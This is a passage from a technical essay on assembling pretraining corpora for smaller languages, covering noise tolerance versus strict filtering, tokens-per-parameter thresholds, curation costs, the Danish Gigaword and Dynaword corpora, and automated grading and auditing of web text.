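Mohri and colleagues also compared unfiltered text with the RefinedWeb filter on larger pools. They measured how long a billion-parameter model had to train on the unfiltered pool before it beat the best result from the filtered text. It took about one epoch with 670 million tokens, three epochs with 2 billion and ten with 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model also did so with the smallest pool, but never with the largest.

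They extend this trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text only after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, so the developers of the largest models still have good reason to filter.

With a model of a given size, the case for strict filtering gets weaker as the corpus shrinks, because the filtered text runs out sooner. For noise, this is the reverse of what Ciosici and Derczynski predicted. Their prediction could still hold if developers shrink the model along with the corpus, as they often do to save money. But training in these experiments was inexpensive, with most runs taking from under an hour to three days on a single eight-processor machine.

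### Random strings and shuffled words

To see how much noise a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk text to the 670-million-token pool. They made the first by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and stringing them together at random. For the second, they took Common Crawl pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words on each page.

Both kinds made the 15-million-parameter model worse. With the random strings, the gap narrowed as the models grew. Adding random strings equal to 20% of the pool even helped slightly, perhaps because they made the real text harder to memorise.

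The shuffled pages were more useful. For most of these mixtures, the 330-million-parameter model overtook the one trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model trained on a mixture with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

Shuffling destroys grammar but keeps related words together. If someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" are related. The benefit of the shuffled pages suggests that a large enough model can also learn something from a page with missing passages or bad grammar, which is much less damaged than a shuffled one. But the shuffled pages were new material, so their benefit doesn't mean that a developer can scramble an existing corpus without harm.

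The added text did have one lasting drawback. Models trained on the shuffled pages were worse at predicting the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to show whether the document is normal or scrambled. After a few words, there is usually enough context to distinguish the two.

### Why larger models cope with noise

The likely explanation is capacity, meaning how many different patterns a model can store. A large model can learn the patterns in spam and menus without losing what it has learned about ordinary prose, but in a small model, common junk can displace rarer and more useful patterns.

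Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple model, which multiplies its input by a matrix to get its output. The matrix has rank r, which is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The data come from several tasks with one pattern each, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the model can always tell them apart. The lowest possible average squared error is then

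σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

- σ₁ to σ_ρ are the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if its task is more common or has larger outputs.
- ρ is the number of independent patterns in the data.
- The last term is randomness that no model could predict.

The model learns the r strongest patterns, and the rest add to its error. If r is at least ρ, it learns all the patterns, and the only remaining error comes from unavoidable noise.

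Suppose the data contain three unrelated patterns: spam (σ² = 5), news (σ² = 3) and recipes (σ² = 1). A rank-2 model learns spam and news but not recipes, so removing the spam would let it learn recipes. A rank-3 model learns all three, so removing the spam doesn't help it.

This result fits the difference between the 15-million-parameter model and the larger ones. It doesn't explain why unfiltered text was better for the larger models, because the proof assumes unlimited data, and in that case filtered and unfiltered text would work equally well. Unfiltered text probably did better because the filters also removed a lot of useful text, which a small corpus can't replace.

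### When strict filtering wins

Other experiments found that clean text was worth repeating. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with a less strictly filtered RefinedWeb corpus ten times its size. For the same total amount of training, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb on average across 22 tests.

Training for ten epochs on the same text required more weight decay to work well. In the largest model tested, which had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the usual weight decay raised the ten-epoch score from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text still scored higher, at 0.550.

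*Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) reports a similar result in German for models with 350 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens in total. Training for 3.6 passes over a strictly filtered corpus of 28 billion tokens gave an average test score of 39.24, compared with 34.35 for one pass over a random sample of lightly filtered text.

How well a strict filter works, however, depends on how accurate its scores are. Aynetdinov and colleagues also tried a German corpus that another team had filtered with its own classifiers. It scored 33.14, worse than the random sample, which they attribute to the weaker models behind those classifiers. Gao (2021) had already found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, that aggressive filtering could make an English model worse, and suspected the cause was selecting too hard on an imperfect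 score. The risk is probably greater in small languages, which have less text for training a classifier.

These results don't contradict those of Mohri and colleagues, because the experiments differed in how much training and text the models had. Both results come from training on the looser corpus for only one pass, whereas Mohri and colleagues trained on every corpus for as long as it helped. Fang and colleagues themselves expect that repeating the looser corpus a couple of times would probably work better when text is much scarcer than computing power.

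The best share of text to keep depends on computing power even when text is plentiful. The experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) never repeated any text, so scarcity did not affect the results. The best share rose from 3% for training runs of 10²⁰ operations to 10% at about 10²² and 30% at 10²³. A rough fit is F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where F is the percentage to keep and C is the number of operations.

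For a run of 10¹⁹ operations, this formula gives about 2%. The billion-parameter model needed less than half as many operations for one pass over the 670-million-token pool, yet that pass gave a better result than the RefinedWeb text could produce. With plenty of text, a strict filter would have been the better choice for such a short run, so scarcity evidently reversed the result.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports the same reversal within a single experiment on models that match pictures with captions. A filter kept the best 10% of a collection of 128 million pairs. Filtering clearly helped when the model trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats. By about 450 million, the model had trained on each remaining pair more than 30 times, and the unfiltered collection gave better results.

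### How much clean text a model needs

The amount of clean text left per parameter seems to predict whether filtering helps or hurts. The table orders the text experiments by that ratio. The ratio for the 10-billion-token pool is calculated assuming that RefinedWeb keeps 13%, as it does in the smaller pool.

| Experiment | Parameters | Unique tokens, strict | Unique tokens, loose | Strict tokens per parameter | Better text |
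|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | 1 billion | 87 million | 670 million | 0.09 | Loose |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 million | 50 million | 1.6 billion | 0.6 | Loose |
| Mohri and colleagues | 80 million | 87 million | 670 million | 1.1 | Loose |
| Mohri and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 10 billion | 1.3 | Loose |
| Fang and colleagues | 12.6 billion | 25 billion | 252 billion | 2 | Strict |
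| Mohri and colleagues | 15 million | 87 million | 670 million | 6 | Strict |
| Mohri and colleagues | 80 million | 1.3 billion | 10 billion | 16 | Strict |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350 million | 28 billion | 100 billion | 80 | Strict |

The change comes somewhere between one and two tokens per parameter. None of the researchers set out to test this ratio, and they used different filters, measures and amounts of training, so this range is only a rough guide. Fang and colleagues' result could also have been reversed with longer training on the looser corpus.

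If the pattern holds, filtering a corpus down to 250 million tokens would help a model with 50 million parameters (five tokens per parameter) but hurt one with 500 million (half a token per parameter).

The larger model also needs suitable settings. Chai and Xiong's prediction of 164 million parameters for a corpus this size came from one training recipe and cleaned text. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model and still got better results at a billion parameters. The type of model also matters. Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, suffered from repetition sooner than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters.

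### Harm that the loss doesn't measure

Mohri and colleagues measured how well a model predicts clean English, not whether it writes abuse. If large models tolerate junk because they store it separately from ordinary prose, a hateful prompt can still bring it out. In the 4chan experiments, training on abuse helped only when the researchers corrected the model afterwards.

The results also do not apply to illegal material, or to the risk that a model trained many times on the same text will copy personal details from it.

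False statements are a problem even for prediction. A large model can learn to treat spam differently from other text because it looks different. But if a corpus repeatedly gives Copenhagen as the capital of France in otherwise normal prose, the model has no cue to treat those sentences differently, and extra capacity doesn't help.

Filtering improves a model's answers to a question only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the right ones. Suppose nine pages give the right answer and one gives a wrong one. A model that answers in these proportions will be right 90% of the time. If a quality filter removes three of the right pages but keeps the wrong one because it is well written, the model's accuracy falls to six in seven, or 86%. This can easily happen in a small corpus, where few pages cover any one subject.

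Mohri and colleagues think such errors are fairly rare in Common Crawl. They searched it for pages related to exam questions in astronomy, biology, medical genetics and world religions, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. Results for these subjects are weak evidence about politics or health rumours, and no evidence about other languages.

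The pools were also random samples of the web rather than complete crawls of a small language, in which a few sites may supply most of the text. None of these experiments covered further training of an existing large model.

### A rule for small projects

A small project should always remove illegal material, private details and text that is itself abusive. It should also remove pages known to be false and extra copies of the same page, since copies add little and encourage memorisation.

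Clumsy grammar, broken sentences, menus and very short pages are worth keeping if a strict filter would leave less than about one token per parameter and the project has enough compute for several epochs. If the filter would leave well over two tokens per parameter, the cleaner text is probably the better choice.

The main problem with pages in the wrong language is the cost of training on them. Large models tolerated the text that failed the English filter, but a project that trained on a collection like the unfiltered Gilaki one would waste almost all of its training budget.

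A project can vary how many copies of each page it includes, instead of only keeping or deleting pages. Fang and colleagues got slightly better results by including the best documents up to five times, and progressively fewer copies of the rest, than by taking only the best ones. Their corpus was far larger, but the method would also work on a few gigabytes, letting a project favour its best pages while losing fewer of the others.

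A project should test any filter on a model of the size it plans to release. Developers often compare filters on small models, which benefit most from strict filtering. A trial on a model with 15 million parameters could therefore favour a filter that makes a larger final model worse.

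## When automatic collection stops paying

Tuning filters for a language takes about the same effort whether the web holds two gigabytes of text in that language or two hundred, but choosing sources by hand takes more effort the more sources a corpus needs. Hand-picking should therefore take less effort than automatic collection below some corpus size. This is one way to read Ciosici and Derczynski's remark that the advantages of automatic collection can wane. On reasonable assumptions, that size is between one and ten gigabytes, but it can be far larger when libraries and governments supply text in bulk.

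### Four ways to gather text

| Method | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering Common Crawl | Choose filters and thresholds, check samples | Extracts text, identifies languages, removes bad pages and copies |
| Crawling a national domain | Choose a domain, such as .si for Slovenia, and some pages to start from | Follows links within the domain, then extracts and filters the text |
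| Targeted crawling | Choose websites, check licences, write an extraction program for each site | Downloads the sites and runs the programs |
| Assembling sources by hand | Find archives, agree terms with their owners | Converts files, removes copies, checks formatting |

Filtering Common Crawl suits developers who want many languages because one set of programs can process them all, but they usually tune these programs on languages with more text. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, complains that Latvian pages often get only shallow filtering as a result. He combined Latvian text from two large crawls with news, books and other collections, for a total of about 12.8 billion words. He then trained a small language model on a balanced, curated corpus of 123 million words and discarded documents that it predicted badly. This and other cleaning left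 6.43 billion words. Much of the removed text was probably duplicated, since the two crawls overlap. Evidently, a curated corpus too small to train a good model can still help to clean a much larger crawl.

A national domain helps identify a page's language, since most pages under .si are probably in Slovenian. But a .si crawl misses Slovenian pages on .com addresses and picks up English pages written for tourists and foreign customers. *Sequence to sequence pretraining for a less-resourced Slovenian language* (2022) describes a training corpus that combined a crawl of .si with books, newspapers, student theses and informal internet writing, totaling about 4 billion tokens after deduplication.

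With targeted crawling, people can fit the software to each site. Artetxe and colleagues found that their purpose-built programs for 33 Basque websites extracted more and cleaner text than general tools. But someone has to repair such a program whenever a site changes its layout, and the choice of sites can make the corpus narrow, as it did in Basque, where most of the text was news.

Assembling sources by hand is the only one of the four methods that can collect text nobody has put on the web. Its main weakness is that people can only use texts whose owners agree to release them.

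### The cost per gigabyte

At 30 seconds a document, reading a million documents takes about 8,300 hours, or five years of full-time work. A billion documents would take one person about 5,000 years.

People who assemble a corpus by hand judge whole sources instead of individual documents. The Danish Gigaword Corpus has 25 sources and about 5.5 GB of text, so the average source supplies about 0.22 GB. If each source took 16 hours to find, license, convert and check, the whole corpus would take 400 hours, or about 73 hours per gigabyte. One person could do that in ten weeks.

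Suppose tuning filters for one language takes 600 hours, because people have to test thresholds, build word lists, label documents and train trial models. That is 4 hours per gigabyte for Danish, which has about 150 GB of crawled text, and 240 hours per gigabyte for Welsh, which has 2.5 GB.

The two methods cost the same when the corpus size is

F × g / h

where F is the number of hours spent tuning filters, g is the number of gigabytes in an average source and h is the number of hours spent on each source. Below this size, choosing sources is cheaper. The table keeps h at 16.

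| Hours tuning filters | Text per source | Size at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.22 GB | 8 GB |
| 600 | 0.05 GB | 2 GB |
| 100 | 0.22 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 600 | 8 GB | 300 GB |

The hours are guesses, and only the 0.22 GB and 8 GB figures come from real corpora. The first row is close to the size Ciosici and Derczynski had in mind, partly because it uses their own corpus. The second row may be more realistic for a language like Welsh, since languages with little text online often have smaller archives too. The third row describes a project that downloads a ready-made corpus such as FineWeb2 and only adjusts it.

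The last row uses *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), which describes 21 Dutch collections totalling 36 billion tokens, or roughly 8 GB each. Van Oort and colleagues made most of these with organisations that held the text, or by adding machine-generated material. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) gathers 154.56 billion tokens of German from established providers with verifiable licences. Hand assembly can therefore produce large corpora too, but it requires institutions with a lot of text and permission to share it, which German and Dutch have and many smaller languages lack.

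The model leaves out computing. A project that starts from raw Common Crawl has to process all of it to find 2.5 GB of Welsh, so the computing needed per gigabyte is highest for the rarest languages. FineWeb2 already includes the results of this processing, so projects willing to use its version don't have to repeat it.

It also assumes that every source is of average size, but sources vary widely. The five largest sources in the Danish Gigaword Corpus supply 69% of its words, and the 12 smallest supply 1.3%. People who start with the largest archives get their first few gigabytes with little effort, and each further gigabyte takes more. Curation therefore takes less effort than the average suggests for a small corpus, and more for a large one.

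### Checking a sample

A random sample is enough to estimate roughly how much of a corpus is faulty. If a share p of the documents is faulty, the chance that n random documents contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if someone reads 300 random documents and finds no faults, the true rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). At 30 seconds per document, the reading takes two and a half hours, however large the corpus is.

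As a shortcut, the upper limit is about 3/n. Getting it down to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 documents and 25 hours.

A sample of 300 documents with no faults can't rule out rare illegal items. A corpus of a million documents could pass this test and still contain almost 10,000 faulty ones. Suppose ten of the million are illegal to possess. A sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to read about 259,000 documents, which takes nearly 2,200 hours. About seven of the ten would still be among the unread documents. Developers have to search for such items directly, for example with lists of known illegal material, or avoid sources likely to contain them.

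A sample also reveals only faults that the reader can recognise, so pirated text and fluent false statements may go unnoticed.

Curation makes sampling more informative because people can check each source separately. Reading 300 documents from each of 25 sources takes about 63 hours and gives a separate limit on the share of bad documents in each source. A single sample of 300 from the whole corpus might include nothing from a small source and so miss even serious problems there.

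### The Danish Gigaword Corpus

Derczynski and colleagues built their 1,045-million-word Danish corpus without project funding. They wanted text from many periods, settings, dialects and social groups, partly because a crawl overrepresents recent writing and partly because software confuses Danish with Norwegian.

| Kind of text | Million words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, tax rules and court cases | 308.8 | 30% |
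| Social media | 261.4 | 25% |
| Subtitles, debates and other speech | 239.4 | 23% |
| Common Crawl | 101.0 | 10% |
| Wikipedia, books and religious texts | 92.2 | 9% |
| News | 40.0 | 4% |
| Other | 1.2 | 0.1% |

Some of this text would be very hard to get from a crawl. For example, volunteers scanned and proofread about 400,000 words in the dialect of the island of Bornholm, which hardly appears on the web. Researchers contributed transcripts of private conversations whose speakers had agreed to their release.

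The team also handled privacy separately for each source. They removed the names of people who had posted on social media, and they distributed tweets only as identification numbers, with a program to download the text. If an author deletes a tweet, it disappears from later copies of the corpus.

But the corpus is far from a balanced sample of Danish. One debate forum, Heste-nettet ("the horse net"), supplies 228.9 million words, which is 22% of the total and nearly six times as much as all the news. If certain insults are common on the forum, a model trained on this corpus will probably learn them. Derczynski and colleagues didn't measure how much abuse the forum contains.

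Legal text dominates the corpus because Danish law requires some official text to be open, while publishers restrict access to their newspapers and novels. The team acknowledged that their selection reflected what was available, and hoped for more donations of news and literature.

Their largest news source contains 30 million words from national newspapers. To get publishers' permission to release them, the people who prepared the text shortened and scrambled the articles so that no four neighbouring sentences stayed together, changed most names, and replaced rare words with others of similar frequency and grammatical form. For example, "There are sardines in the fridge" became "There are divorce cases in the insurance company". The result is still useful for studying grammar, but a model can't use it to learn facts or how to write an article.

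Even this standard example of a curated corpus included automatically gathered text, since about a tenth of it came from Common Crawl.

### From Gigaword to Dynaword

By 2025, standards had become stricter and parts of the corpus no longer met them. Enevoldsen and colleagues started Danish Dynaword from the corpus's publicly available sections, but left out the Common Crawl pages and the tweets because their licences were unclear. They also dropped the scrambled newspapers, which were incoherent, and a small number of copyrighted subtitles. Together, the excluded texts made up about 16% of the older corpus.

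They had good reason to be cautious. The Danish model that disappeared after legal threats came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, and the 1.2-terabyte Nordic Pile was never released, presumably because of copyright.

Dynaword therefore requires a licence that anyone can trace. For example, the record for *Alice in Wonderland* should state that the author died in 1898, not just that the book is in the public domain. When someone proposes a source, the maintainers check that it is readable Danish and that the person offering it has the right to license it. They can ask university lawyers about difficult cases. They rejected the Danish part of another open collection because errors in the scanned text had made most of it unreadable.

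The corpus has grown quickly. Enevoldsen and colleagues reported 4.8 billion tokens, and Danish Foundation Models' later description, *Danish Dynaword*, gives 6.78 billion, which is still only about a quarter of what FineWeb2 has in Danish.

Strict licensing has also made the text in the corpus more official and much older. Legal and administrative text now makes up 47% of it. Another 15% comes from out-of-copyright newspapers printed between 1660 and 1849, while modern news accounts for less than 1%. *Polish DynaWord*, a sister project with 6.22 billion tokens from 11 sources, has a similar imbalance. Its next version is meant to give less weight to legal-style text and may add filtered pages from the modern Polish web, so automatic collection could fill a gap left by curation.

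Old text also contains the prejudices of its time. Danish Foundation Models warns that the works of N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century writer and pastor, contain nationalist views and criticism of Germans that modern readers may find offensive. His works make up only about 0.2% of the corpus, but the old newspapers contain nearly a hundred times as much text, almost all of it from before Denmark abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies in 1848. Nobody has reported how much prejudice the newspapers contain, and a toxicity classifier trained on modern forum comments might miss a lot of it.

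Open contribution creates another risk. Enevoldsen and colleagues found large changes to the data difficult to review, and worried that an attacker could use one to plant harmful text.

They also tested whether the new selection of sources was better by training billion-parameter models on Gigaword and on an equal amount of Dynaword, then measuring perplexity on six collections of Danish text. When they trained from scratch, the Dynaword model's perplexity was about 18% lower on average. When they continued training Google's Gemma 3, it was only 2.6% lower, and on Wikipedia articles from 2025 it was slightly higher.

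The choice of sources made a large difference when the small corpus was the model's only training text, but little difference when the model had already learned from a huge one. The first figure may make Dynaword look better than it is, since four of the six test collections came from it, although the team kept them out of the training text. Both corpora are also mostly curated, so a comparison with the same amount of crawled Danish would be a better test of automatic collection.

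### Models that grade documents

AI systems can now do much of the reading. *propella-1* (2026) introduces small models that grade documents on several properties in 57 languages, at 27 documents a second on one high-end processor. At that speed, a million documents take about ten hours and a billion take about 10,300 hours. *propella-1* measures accuracy by agreement with a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the grades could repeat that model's mistakes.

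Curators can also use such grades. Danish Foundation Models' *Dynaword Staging/Sandbox*, a test page for a newer version of the Danish corpus, describes labels from propella-1 that let users filter by quality, safety and personal information.

The Hindi corpus GigaLekh is an example of using a grader at a much larger scale. For *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2026) collected about 90 billion tokens from Common Crawl and existing datasets. They had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, grade 320,000 randomly chosen documents for toxicity and educational value, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Grading all 83 million documents this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller classifier to predict the model's grades.

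The classifier gave the same toxicity grade as Qwen to 70% of test documents, and the same educational grade to 72%. Agreement was higher when the grades were reduced to two classes:

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, averaged over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic or acceptable | 89.57% | 0.74 |
| High or low educational value | 91.29% | 0.81 |

An accuracy of almost 90% doesn't show that a classifier detects toxic documents well, because it can score well just by recognising the many acceptable ones. The two toxicity figures together imply an F1 of only about 0.54 for the toxic documents. A classifier would get that score if it found 54% of them and 54% of its warnings were right.

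The classifier's accuracy on the whole corpus is even less certain. The team set aside 498,892 documents, 0.6% of the corpus, as toxic, but the test figures imply that the classifier flagged at least 6% of the test documents. The test set therefore probably had a much higher share of toxic text than the corpus. The test figures also measure agreement with Qwen, and Hindi speakers might have graded the documents differently.

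A small project could grade its documents with Qwen itself instead of a classifier that imitates it. Grading a million documents this way would take only about three times as much work as Fatimah and colleagues put into their sample. It would avoid the classifier's errors, though not Qwen's.

### An agent that audits a corpus

Grading finds faults that developers already have in mind. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find faults that nobody had described to it. They gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tools to search, count and sample documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which contains 26.5 million documents from 351,844 websites. The agent could read up to 300 documents per run. When it found a pattern, it wrote a rule that selected similar documents throughout the corpus.

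Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven rules. A native speaker then judged documents from each rule, without knowing which rule had selected them, and counted a document as faulty if it was junk or wasn't proper Slovak.

| What the rule was meant to find | Share of corpus | Selected documents judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free web hosting | 5.32% | 74% |
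| Adult spam (three rules) | 0.20% to 0.39% | 83% to 100% |
| Machine-translated sites | 0.28% | 7% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 81% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 53% |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 8% |

The content farm was by far the largest find. Its 1.4 million machine-generated pages were longer than average and made up 12.3% of all words in the corpus. In one 2023 snapshot, they accounted for 38.7% of the Slovak documents. They passed FineWeb2's filters because they looked like unique pages clearly written in Slovak, and 86.6% of them would have passed much stricter thresholds. A crawl limited to Slovakia's national domain, .sk, would have excluded them because all of them were on web.app and firebaseapp.com addresses.

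The other results show why people should check such rules before deleting anything. The rule for machine-translated sites selected documents that were no worse than random ones. The rule for mislabelled Czech was right only about half the time, so applying it would remove nearly as many good documents as bad. These rates are rough because one person judged 12 to 21 documents per rule. Nobody measured how many faulty documents the rules missed.

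Šuppa and colleagues also found faults more cheaply without the agent. They showed the same model 300 documents with low language-identification scores and asked it to propose rules, without giving it any tools. This cost $1.03, and the native speaker's judgements supported four of the rules, compared with two or three from each agent run. Even a random sample of 300 documents would contain about 16 pages from the content farm, so a person reading it would probably have noticed the farm in an afternoon. The agent added an exact count and an explanation of how the pages had got through.

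The rules ran over the whole Slovak corpus in 0.7 seconds because they relied on information that FineWeb2 and a later project had already calculated for each document. Having the model classify every document instead would cost about $3.42 per thousand documents, or $90,456 for the whole corpus, even if it read only the first 400 characters of each. For a corpus of a million documents, this would cost about $3,400, which even a small project might afford.

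If tools like these cut the time spent tuning filters from 600 hours to 100, hand-picking takes less work than automatic collection only up to about 1.4 GB, rather than about 8 GB. The tools speed up hand-picking less, because much of that work is finding the owners of text and persuading them to share it.
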